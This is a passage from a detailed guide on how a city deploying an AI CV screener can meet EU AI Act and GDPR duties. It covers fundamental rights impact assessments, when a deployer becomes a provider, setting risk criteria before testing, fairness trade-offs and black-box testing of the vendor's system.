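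Step 2 is most convincing for Article 27, which requires an assessment of "specific risks of harm", but step 5 is open to doubt there because a person can identify a risk without measuring it. For example, an official might suspect that the screener undervalues foreign degrees, or a migrants' association might raise the possibility. The European Commission's *Recital 96* suggests consulting representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, and does not mention tests.

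Under the same recital, deployers are expected to consider relevant information "including but not limited to" the provider's instructions. A city that only copied the vendor's list of risks would not meet that expectation. It also could not wait for monitoring to reveal the risks, because Article 27 requires the assessment before first use.

The main objection is that the Act gives the job of testing to providers. Article 9 expressly requires a provider to test its system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. Article 26 tells deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and has no similar sentence about testing. This division is also practical, because one thorough set of tests by a vendor is better than 500 poor ones by the employers who buy its product, and a small school may have nobody who can test the software it buys. Authorities can fine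 deployers for breaching Article 26, but a court would hesitate to uphold a fine for neglecting a duty that the article doesn't state.

This objection rules out a general duty to test, but it is weaker where the deployer knows about a gap in the vendor's testing. The city can reasonably rely on the vendor's tests if they cover applications like its own, but not for applicants with Romanian CVs if the vendor has written that it never tested one. The best reading is probably that deployers must have evidence for the particular judgements the Act requires them to make, and that sometimes only a test can provide it. No court has ruled on this because the duties do not apply yet.

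Equality law gives the city a more immediate reason to test. Article 26 leaves a deployer's other legal duties in place, and EU law already prohibits employers from discriminating indirectly, even unintentionally. If a rejected applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. A city that had never tested its screener would have little evidence, and the vendor's CE mark would not show how the city treated its own applicants.

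### The express duty in US federal policy

In the United States, by contrast, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set this requirement in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This would normally include AI that screens applicants for federal jobs.

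The memorandum also requires an agency to test a system when it has no access to the source code, the model or the training data. The agency can submit queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The European city could use either method, but the first is safer because a vendor that receives the test cases in advance could adjust its product to them.

The American duty binds only federal agencies, not cities or private employers, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. It comes from an executive memorandum, M-25-21, which is easier to change than a law. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt its practices, and it replaced one that was about a year old. Anyone citing it as current policy should check with the OMB first.

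M-25-21 is evidence for the objection to the argument about implied duties. It explicitly calls for the user of a system to test it, and does so in only a few sentences.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 applies to three kinds of deployer: bodies governed by public law, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of areas covered by such public services.

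The first two kinds of deployer must assess any high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The city therefore has to assess its CV screener. A private hospital that provides a public service would apparently have to assess one too, even though hiring is not the service it provides. An ordinary bank would have to assess its credit-scoring system but not its recruitment tool.

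The assessment has six elements. The table shows what the city might write for each and where it could find the information.

| Element | Example for the CV screener | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Recruiters see applicants for every advertised post in order of score | The city's own procedures |
| The period and frequency of use | For each vacancy, over a two-year contract | Recruitment plans |
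| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, including those with foreign degrees or career breaks | Statistics on past applications |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Suitable applicants with foreign degrees score too low for anyone to read their CVs | The vendor's instructions, consultation and, where these are not enough, tests |
| How the deployer will carry out human oversight | A recruiter also reads a random sample from the bottom half of the list | The vendor's instructions and a trial with recruiters |
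| What happens if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | The head of recruitment can stop the screener, and applicants can ask a person to review their application | The city's own rules |

The vendor doesn't have most of this information. The fourth element depends most on the vendor's documents, and Article 27 requires the city to take into account the information the vendor provides under Article 13. Gaps in the documents also do the most damage there, because an official may be tempted to write "no known risks" when nobody has looked for any.

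The duty applies to the first use of the system, and the city must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed. In "similar cases", it may rely on an earlier assessment or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. The Act does not define similarity. Two cities that use the same screener for the same posts may not qualify if half of one city's applicants have foreign degrees and almost none of the other's do, because the risks are different. A vendor's assessment based on private software companies would be even less similar to the city's case. The city could probably reuse parts of the vendor's risk analysis, but the vendor cannot know how this city's recruiters work or who handles its complaints.

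A public body may assess more than the six elements. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, so national authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously before deployment. The Act's rules for providers, by contrast, are fully harmonised so that AI products can circulate freely in the EU. On this view, a city may add its own tests to the assessment, but a national law that imposed extra technical requirements on every provider would be much harder to defend.

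### Overlap with the data protection assessment

The city will probably also need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and using software to rank job applicants very likely meets that test. This duty already applies, so a city that introduces the screener in early 2027 can't postpone the assessment until the Act's high-risk rules begin.

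The two assessments share a lot of material, such as the description of the system and the risks of unfair treatment. Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one (Springlex, 2024), which left deployers to work out how much they could omit. The amended text lets them refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. Where a data protection assessment is necessary, Article 26 also requires deployers to use the vendor's Article 13 information in it, so a gap in the vendor's documents can weaken both assessments.

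A test result can also serve both assessments. If the city compares scores for CVs with domestic degrees to scores for CVs with foreign degrees, it can record the result in the data protection assessment now and refer to it in the other assessment later.

### The draft template of November 2026

The European Commission published a draft template on 16 November 2026 that turns the six elements into questions. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to the market surveillance authority. The Commission also plans an online version that deployers can fill in directly.

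The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with a deadline of 4 December 2026 to volunteer. These trials could show whether deployers can answer the draft's questions with the information vendors give them.

The Commission's announcement does not mention what a deployer should do when the provider's information is missing, although the accompanying notice covers how the assessment relates to the provider's obligations. A city missing this information could describe the problem in the consultation and ask for a way to record it on the form.

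Meanwhile, the safest approach is for the city to write down what it doesn't know. "The vendor has not tested CVs in Romanian, and we have not measured the error rate" answers the risk question more honestly than a blank or a reassuring phrase, and it alerts the authority that receives the form. But admitting the gap doesn't protect those applicants, and the city would still have to explain why it thinks it can use the screener for them.

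Some summaries could mislead a public body about when the duty begins. The law firm Cooley lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for systems intended for public authorities, without limiting it to older systems. Another firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives that date only in a note to the rule for systems already on the market. A city that buys a new product after December 2027 should not count on the extra time.

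### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

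The deployer then becomes the provider of that system and takes on all the provider's obligations, including the express duty to test. The original company is no longer the system's provider, though it may have to cooperate with the new one. A city could become the provider by accident if it presented the vendor's screener to applicants as the "City Talent Finder", with the city's logo and no agreement about who is responsible.

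The second situation depends on the meaning of "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking external applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess its own staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Schnurr considers it less clear whether only extending the system to all the retailer's advertised jobs would be one.

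A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. That would save some work, but the city would still need a quality management system, technical documentation and a signed declaration of conformity, and few cities would want to become providers just to adjust a product they had bought.

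#### Changing a threshold

Suppose the manual lets customers set the shortlist cut-off between 50 and 80 points, and the city lowers it from 70 to 60. If the vendor's conformity assessment covered that range, the vendor foresaw the change, so it is not a substantial modification and the city remains a deployer.

Schnurr treats a similar case as uncertain. In that case, a customer changes both the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's settings page, which could change the system's risks without new code or data. The uncertainty is reasonable because a vendor may offer settings it hasn't assessed. For example, a slider might run from 0 to 100 when the vendor tested the product only at 70. The city should ask which settings the conformity assessment covers. Schnurr notes that vendors have some choice in how much the initial assessment covers, and a broader one leaves less to reassess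 later.

The city should test the new cut-off even if it is clearly within the limits. Lowering it will put more people on the shortlist, and the share of suitable applicants among them may fall.

#### Rewriting a prompt

Writing a job description is ordinary use, even if the text goes straight to the language model. It is less clear whether ordinary use includes editing the instructions that tell the model how to judge applicants, if the product lets the city do that. Schnurr lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

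An official's edit to the screener's instructions could affect compliance with the Act's requirements if the vendor had not foreseen the edit and it made the screener treat groups differently. Correcting a spelling mistake would not normally matter, but an official might add "recommend only the top 10%", the kind of instruction that contributed to differences between groups in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

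The city may therefore need to test the screener to find out whether the city is still a deployer. It could run the same 200 applications with the old and the new instructions, then compare the scores overall and for each group. Similar scores would suggest that the change was minor but wouldn't settle the question, because the Act doesn't specify how large an effect a minor change can have. Schnurr suggests that guidance should focus on whether a change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness. Until there is such guidance, the city would do better to get the vendor's written approval before it changes the instructions.

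Schnurr proposes that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates has together become substantial. A city can do something similar by comparing the current version with the one it first approved, as well as with last month's.

#### Fine-tuning on local data

The city will probably become a provider if it trains the model further on its past hiring decisions. The training changes how the system scores applicants and could teach the model any prejudices earlier recruiters had. The city would also have to meet the Act's data rules for the records it used in training.

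The main exception is where the vendor planned for customers to do this, assessed the effects in advance, set limits on the data and specified tests to run afterwards. Retraining on new data of the same kind is a less clear case. Schnurr describes a human resources department that regularly retrains its system on the last twelve months of applications, which might slightly change how well it performs for different groups. Whether that counts as maintenance depends largely on what the original assessment allowed.

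Fine-tuning can also make an organisation the provider of a general-purpose model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs is unlikely to do that. If it did, the city could not rely on the lenient treatment of models for purely internal use under the Act because, as Schnurr explains, this does not extend to uses that affect people's rights.

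The city can avoid most of this by asking the vendor to do the fine-tuning. The vendor would then be modifying the system, and would have to decide whether it needs a new conformity assessment.

#### Ranking CVs with a general chatbot

If the city decides to rank applicants with its general office chatbot, it becomes a provider even if it doesn't modify the chatbot, as long as the chatbot was not already high-risk. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that connects a general-purpose system to a tool for filtering applicants.

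The difficult cases are those in which the chatbot doesn't rank applicants. Recruiters might ask it to summarise long CVs or tabulate each applicant's skills, experience and degrees, and then do the ranking themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such uses are close enough to a high-risk purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. A summary can still influence the outcome, since a recruiter won't credit a qualification that the chatbot left out. A table of skills with a column headed "overall fit" would be very close to a ranking.

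The law is also unclear about cases where nobody at the city makes a decision. One recruiter might paste forty CVs into the chatbot, and colleagues might gradually copy the habit. An AI agent asked to "help fill this vacancy" might rank the applicants as one step in a longer task. Article 25(1)(c) refers to someone modifying the intended purpose, which fits a deliberate decision much better than either of these cases. Schnurr recommends guidance on both. In the meantime, the city should have a written rule on what staff may do with applications in general tools, and should enforce it, because tolerating the practice for a year would start to look like a deliberate decision.

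### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To find out whether the screener treats ethnic groups differently, the city might want to know applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Age, sex and the country where an applicant earned a degree are not on that list, so the city can compare scores by these under the ordinary data protection rules. Guessing ethnicity from surnames would not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice has treated data that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic as sensitive too.

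Before the 2026 amendment, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The new rule, in Article 4a, also covers other AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but according to Cooley the Parliament and the Council restored the "strict necessity" standard. Besides the conditions on trying other data first and on sharing, Orrick lists safeguards such as replacing names and other direct identifiers, controlling access and deleting the data promptly. Orrick adds that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias.

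The Commission's November 2025 proposal expressly extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems. The summaries by Orrick and Cooley do not mention whether the final text kept that extension, so the city's data protection officer should check the wording of Article 4a before anyone collects data on ethnicity.

Even if deployers are included, the city would often fail the strict necessity test, because it could compare made-up CVs that differ only in a sign of ethnicity, without using sensitive data about any real person. If this comparison answers the question, the city can hardly claim to need its applicants' actual ethnicity.

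Testers need real data when the bias depends on details they didn't think to change. The screener might mark down applicants from certain schools or neighbourhoods, or those who volunteered at a particular kind of charity, and made-up CVs may not contain these patterns. If Article 4a did not cover the city, the city could ask applicants for explicit consent. But consent must be freely given, and people who want a job may not feel free to refuse the employer. A separate, voluntary survey that recruiters never see would reduce that pressure, though the people who answered might differ from those who didn't.

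Tests on old applications need a legal basis even if they use no sensitive data. People sent the city their CVs to apply for a job, not to help it test software, and the city may already have been required to delete them. It should decide whether it can reuse the CVs before designing a test that depends on them.

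## Setting risk criteria before testing

The city should decide which results would be good enough before it collects any test cases. Otherwise, a city that has already paid for the screener will find reasons to accept almost any result. A risk criterion is a rule, set before testing, for how much of a given harm or error is acceptable.

| Term | Meaning | Example for the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
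| Metric | A quantity to measure | The share of qualified applicants whom the city wrongly rejects |
| Benchmark score | A result on a fixed set of cases, used to compare many systems | The model picks the better of two CVs in 94% of pairs |
| Risk rating | A judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is | "High" for the rejection of applicants with foreign degrees |
| Risk criterion | A limit on a harm or error, set before testing | The city wrongly rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants |

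A metric doesn't come with a pass mark, so someone has to set one. A benchmark may have a pass mark, but its makers didn't choose the test cases with this city's posts in mind. Officials can use risk ratings to decide which harms to test first, but a rating of "high" doesn't specify any test result that would show it to be wrong.

The city can derive its criteria in five steps:

1. Describe the decision in which staff will use the system.
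2. List the people whom the system could harm, and how.
3. Rate how severe each harm is and how hard it would be to reverse.
4. Choose an error that staff can observe and that stands for the harm.
5. Set a limit on that error, and decide how certain the city must be that the true rate is below it.

Few organisations have practice in setting risk criteria before testing. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts for *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). Many people in the field do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically, according to the EUAA's summary of the report, *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025).

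### The decision and the people it affects

The vendor describes its product as support for recruiters, but the city needs a more specific description. For example, recruiters filling a care post with 300 applications might read the 60 with the highest scores, invite eight people and send everyone else a rejection letter. The screener would then effectively reject the 240 people whose applications no recruiter read, even though a recruiter signs the letters.

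The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) mainly for public authorities that must carry out the assessment under Article 27. Four of the method's five phases happen in sequence: planning, assessing and reducing the impacts, deciding whether to use the system, and monitoring it. The fifth, consulting affected people, continues throughout.

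ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* explains that the deployer identifies risks in the assessment phase by writing scenarios. One for the city might be: "A nurse who trained in Romania applies for a care post. The screener does not recognise the diploma and ranks the application 140th, so nobody opens it." This scenario is more useful than "risk of discrimination" because it includes a group, a cause and a point where someone could have caught the mistake.

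ECNL also lists signs of a weak assessment, such as concluding "minimal risk" without evidence or reading like a justification for a decision already made. A strong assessment considers alternatives, including not using AI. For a post with 25 applicants, reading all the applications may take the city less time than testing the screener.

### Why the city should list risks before reading the vendor's analysis

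People who start from the vendor's list of risks tend to check whether the listed risks are convincing and are less likely to think of missing ones. The list will also lean towards problems the vendor can fix, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. City officials need the instructions for use at the start to learn what the product does, but they can wait to read the vendor's risk analysis until they have written their own.

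*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment that followed this order. A municipality was considering a recruitment product that interviews applicants by chat, scores each answer separately and ranks people by the weighted total. The researchers worked with an outside auditor to diagram the inputs and output of each step, based on the vendor's documentation, a demonstration and four interviews. They then marked the steps where bias could arise, and only afterwards evaluated the vendor's own risk management material.

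The two analyses agreed on many points. The researchers expected little group bias from the scoring models, because each model received only a translated answer to one question. The vendor's statistical tests had detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used set of models.

But the vendor's tests and risk management concentrated on the models and did not fully cover two problems outside them. First, outsourced human assessors sometimes did the scoring instead. They read the whole interview, so they could pick up hints about a candidate's background that the models never received, and recruiters could not see whether a score came from a model or a person. Second, recruiters could not change a score. This made accepting the ranking much less work than correcting it, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what software suggests.

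The researchers also modelled three ways of using the product for jobs with many applicants:

- As a filter before the recruiters' video interviews, it would have no influence on later steps.
- If recruiters saw its scores alongside their own interviews, they would have no rule for weighing the two.
- If it replaced the interviews, recruiters would choose from a list that it had made alone, and its errors could fully affect who got the job.

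An error rate that is tolerable in the first arrangement may be unacceptable in the third, so the city has to describe its decision before it sets any limits.

The study covered a single case, and the researchers left out some details to keep it anonymous. One of them co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment. There was also no comparison team that read the vendor's risk analysis first. The study is therefore good evidence that an independent analysis can find gaps in a vendor's, but much weaker evidence that reading the vendor's analysis later made the difference. Waiting to read it takes almost no extra effort, though, so the city might as well do so. Three months after the assessment, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines to its hiring process.

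Once the city has its own list, it can compare it with the vendor's. It should ask the vendor about any risk that appears only on the city's list, and add any sensible item from the vendor's list that its officials missed. The vendor knows its product better than they do and has probably thought of technical problems that they didn't.

### Rating severity and choosing an observable error

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes rating likelihood and severity for each affected right. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. For the nurse in the scenario, the harm is easy to reverse while the post is open, because a recruiter can still read the application, but nearly irreversible once someone else has signed the contract. The harm is also graver if the nurse applies for eight posts and the screener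 makes the same mistake each time.

Mantelero does not let a good result for one right compensate for a bad result for another. If the screener protected applicants' privacy better than the old procedure but discriminated more, the city would still have to deal with the discrimination. This is also a reason not to add or multiply ratings into a single total. If likelihood and severity were each rated from 1 to 5 and multiplied, a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare disaster (1 × 5) would both get 5.

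A harm rated severe and hard to reverse calls for a low limit and strong evidence in the later steps. The city can also make a harm easier to reverse, for instance by waiting two weeks before sending rejection letters.

Nobody can directly observe that an applicant "lost a fair chance", so the city has to choose an error that stands for it. One option is to count the qualified applicants who rank below the last application that recruiters must read. This is better than counting qualified applicants who get low scores, because a low score does no damage if a recruiter reads the application anyway. The city could count an applicant as qualified if two recruiters who have not seen the score independently judge that the person meets the essential requirements in the advertisement. A third recruiter would decide where they disagree.

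This error depends on how many applications recruiters read as well as on the software. If 80 of the 300 applicants are qualified and recruiters read only 60 applications, they miss at least 20 qualified people, or 25%, even with a perfect ranking. To miss no more than 10%, they would have to read at least 72. A city that sets the limit without checking how many applications its recruiters have time to read may blame the vendor for errors that the software didn't cause.

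### Where the limit comes from

The city could start by measuring how well its recruiters do now. It could give them a set of applications without scores, under normal time pressure, and measure what share of the qualified applicants they miss. If they miss 14%, a limit of 14% would allow the same miss rate as now, while a limit of 10% would require an improvement.

This baseline shows what the city already tolerates, but using it can also preserve old unfairness. The 14% might be an average of 12% for applicants with domestic degrees and 25% for those with foreign ones. In the municipality that Brännström and colleagues studied, recruiters relied heavily on self-recorded videos, which may have exposed applicants to bias about looks and speech before anyone introduced AI. Software can also do more damage at the same error rate, because a systematic error in the screener affects every vacancy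 in the city, not just those handled by one recruiter.

Equality law sets a minimum standard but gives few numbers. The best-known figure comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, which treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. EU law has no fixed percentage. A court considers whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it. The city can use the four-fifths figure as a warning sign, but staying above it would not protect the city in a European court.

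A third way is to compare the harm of missing a qualified applicant with the cost of reading more applications. Suppose the city thinks finding one more qualified applicant is worth reading 20 more applications. Recruiters should then keep reading down the list as long as the next application has at least a 1 in 20 chance of coming from a qualified person. If a trial shows that 10% of qualified applicants rank below that point, this comparison supports a limit of about 10%. The method's weakness is that the city pays for the reading while the missed applicant bears most of the loss, so a city that counts only its own costs will stop too early.

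People who might be affected can tell the city things that it can't calculate. A migrants' association may know that the names of Romanian nursing diplomas have changed, or that many applicants translate their own CVs. ECNL gives a similar example from welfare systems, where migrant organisations can point out language barriers and mismatched documents that lead to wrongful denials. But a few representatives can't consent to errors on behalf of all applicants, and it is hard to say in the abstract whether one wrong rejection in ten is acceptable. The city will probably learn more by asking which groups it should check and how a rejected person could get a second look. It should then record what it changed as a result, because ECNL also lists consultation without influence as a sign of a weak assessment.

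None of these methods is sufficient alone. A deployer can sensibly combine them by treating the law as a minimum, refusing to do worse than present practice for any group, using costs to decide how much further to go, and consulting before setting the figure. In this example, the city arrives at 10%.

### What the risk-management standards offer

The European standard on risk management for the AI Act, prEN 18228, is still a draft, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published as *AI Risk Management* (2026). It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels that a deployer could adopt as its limit. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so whoever applies the standard must decide what that level is.

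The draft is still useful to a deployer. It counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, alongside injury, even if the person affected is unaware of it. It defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and recommends it both for setting criteria and for evaluating risks. It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall remaining risk, and an annex on criteria for interference with rights. Under the standard, providers will be expected to have written criteria, so the city can ask the vendor for them. If the vendor's criteria accept a 20% rate of wrong rejections, the product was not designed for the city's needs.

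The bodies submitted the draft for comment in May 2026, and the German standards institute took comments from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The text may change little before then, because an exceptional measure lets AI standards skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends positively, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

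After publication, the standard will count as harmonised only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the EU has done this for EN 18286, the quality management standard.

ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management, is written for organisations of any kind, so in that respect it suits a deployer better than the European draft. An organisation following it chooses its criteria before assessing risks, then moves on to treatment, monitoring and recording. But the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are normally the organisation's own. A city that follows it mechanically could record wrongly rejecting a nurse as a risk to the city's reputation. The European draft starts from the person harmed and expressly excludes risks faced by organisations. The city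 can take its process from ISO 31000 and its definition of harm from the draft. ISO 31000 contains recommendations rather than requirements, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act. Its second edition dates from 2018, and readers who want to cite it can check ISO's catalogue for a newer one.

### The city's written criteria

The table shows what the city might write for care posts. An official should date and sign it before anyone runs a test.

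| Error | Limit | What happens if the result is outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified applicant ranks below the last application that recruiters must read | At most 10%, overall and in each group that matters locally, with the upper confidence limit below 10% | Recruiters read every application for these posts |
| Two CVs that differ only in the country of the degree get scores more than five points apart | At most 5% of pairs, with the upper confidence limit below 5% | The vendor corrects the product and the city tests it again |
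| The written reason contains a false statement about the applicant | At most 5% of reasons, with the upper confidence limit below 5% | The city hides the reasons from recruiters |
| Recruiters read a much smaller share of one group's applications than of another's | Each group's share must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's | The city reviews its job requirements and procedure |
| The screener gives a protected characteristic, such as age, as a reason for a low score | No confirmed case | The city suspends use and investigates |

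The upper confidence limit is roughly the highest true error rate that is plausible given the test results. Requiring it to be below 10% means the measured rate must be well below 10%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a system tested on 100 qualified applicants would pass with four wrong rejections and fail with five.

The limit applies to each group separately because an acceptable overall rate of 8% could combine 6% for 900 qualified applicants with domestic degrees and 26% for 100 with foreign ones. This city might apply the limit to people with foreign degrees, people over 50 and people with career breaks. Another city might choose other groups, depending on who applies.

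Small groups need a separate rule. If the test includes only 20 qualified applicants from a group, the system will fail for that group even if it wrongly rejects none of them, because 20 cases are too few to rule out a wrongful rejection rate above 10%. The city should decide beforehand whether it will then add test cases or have recruiters read all of that group's applications. It should keep the group in the table, since the vendor often hasn't tested the groups with the least data either.

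### When two kinds of equality conflict

The first row of the table requires a low error rate in every group, and the fourth compares the shares of applications that recruiters read. A system can meet one of these criteria and fail the other, although both sound like equal treatment. In this example, the screener has the same error rates in both groups because it ranks 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in each group high enough for recruiters to read.

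| | Domestic degrees | Foreign degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified, and a recruiter reads the application | 45 | 18 |
| Unqualified, and a recruiter reads the application | 5 | 8 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate (share of applications read) | 50% | 26% |

The error rates are equal, but applicants with foreign degrees are selected at about half the rate of those with domestic degrees. To equalise the selection rates without reading more than the current 76 applications, recruiters would have to read 38 from each group. They would then miss at least 12 of the 50 qualified applicants with domestic degrees (24%), but might miss none of the 20 with foreign degrees.

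The conflict doesn't come from a fault in the screener. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, m the share of qualified people whom the city wrongly rejects, and f the share of unqualified people whose applications recruiters read. Then:

selection rate = q × (1 − m) + (1 − q) × f

If m and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is:

(q₁ − q₂) × (1 − m − f)

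In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. The difference disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if m and f add up to 1. In the second case, an unqualified application is as likely to reach a recruiter as a qualified one, so the screener is useless.

A city can reduce the conflict by having recruiters read further down the list for everybody. Fewer qualified people in either group then lose their chance, and the main drawback is the extra reading time. The conflict becomes unavoidable when places are scarce, as with interviews. Setting a lower cut-off for only one group would also treat people differently by background, so the city would need legal advice first.

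For this decision, the firm limit should apply to the error rate, because it measures the harm the city identified, which is a qualified person losing a fair chance. But the error rate depends on the city's definition of "qualified", which may itself be unfair. If the advertisement requires a national certificate that care assistants don't need, many capable people with foreign training will count as unqualified. This problem can show up in the gap in selection rates but not in the error rate, so the city's table lists a review of the job requirements as the response to such a gap.

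### Whether a right can have a threshold

A human rights lawyer might reject the whole exercise. If the city accepts a 10% rate, it plans for one qualified person in ten to lose a fair chance, and that person has the same right to equal treatment as the other nine. A court hearing a discrimination claim decides whether the employer discriminated against this person and whether the law allows any justification, not how the employer treats applicants on average. On this view, an employer either respects a right or violates it, and a score can't determine which. The definitions in prEN 18228 support part of this argument, because an interference with a right need not cause any damage, and some rights are absolute, meaning nothing can justify limiting them.

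The city uses the 10% limit to decide when it must stop and look more closely, not to define a violation. Nobody has a right to an interview, and a recruiter who overlooks a good application has made a mistake but has not necessarily infringed a fundamental right. An applicant who complains should get an individual review whether the error rate is 3% or 12%, because the lower rate does not excuse discrimination and the higher rate does not prove it. Without a limit, the screener would still make errors, and the city would have whatever error rate resulted without anyone having agreed to it.

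This reply holds in principle, but officials under pressure may treat a pass as permission, and a manager who hears that the result is within the 10% limit may stop asking which applicants make up the 10%. The city can reduce that danger by requiring someone to read the wrongly rejected applications even after a pass, to see whether they have anything in common. Mantelero's refusal to offset one right against another also helps, because it means a good average can't make up for a bad result for one group.

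For direct discrimination, the lawyer is right. EU law allows an employer very few justifications for treating someone worse because of ethnic origin, religion or disability, and the city should not set an acceptable rate. A test can't prove that the true rate is zero, but the city can refuse to tolerate any case it finds. If the screener marks down one applicant for being "close to retirement" and a recruiter confirms it, the city should suspend its use, however good the other results are.

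## Designing and running tests with limited access to the system

Once the city has set its limits, it has to find out whether the CV screener meets them. Nobody at the city can look inside the language model, and the vendor may not reveal the instructions it gives the model. The city can still check most of its criteria by submitting applications and comparing the scores with its own recruiters' judgement.

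### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the city can do | What it still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Check which posts and groups the vendor's tests covered, and reweight the results | How the product handles the city's own applications |
| Outputs only | Submit applications and examine the scores and reasons (black-box testing) | Which model version and settings produced a score |
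| Outputs with logs and settings | Link each score to a version, date and cut-off, and repeat a test under the same settings | What happened inside the model |
| Supervised access to the vendor's test environment | Run thousands of cases on a fixed version, and change the vendor's instructions one at a time | What the model company trained the model on |

A vendor may offer "grey-box access", which has two meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for access to logs, prompts and settings but not to the model's weights, and consider this the usual position of a company that deploys someone else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. The city's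 contract should list the logs and settings by name, because the city needs them much more than the internals.

Logs matter because a model company can change its model without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the earlier result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend recording inputs and outputs with their times and the API version. The city can keep this log in a spreadsheet, but only the vendor can tell the city which version was running.

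*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and internal test results. A city with no machine learning staff would learn more from the vendor's signed test reports than from the model's weights.

Sometimes a vendor will share its test data but not let anyone test the product freely. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage. They compared results between groups using totals, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or blurring details in the individual records to protect privacy could make the comparisons unreliable. The city may therefore be better off with exact counts, such as how many qualified applicants in each age group the product ranked too low, than with thousands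 of anonymised CVs. Counts are also easier for the vendor to release, although the city can't check the labels behind them.

A test environment may differ from the product that recruiters use. After a supervised session, the city should resubmit about 50 of the same cases through the live product and compare the scores. It should also keep some cases the vendor has never seen.

### Which gaps a test can fill

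| Documentation gap | Test that could fill it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Known but withheld | Compare error rates between groups on the city's own labelled applications | Outputs |
| Never measured | Find or write cases of the missing kind and have recruiters label them | Outputs |
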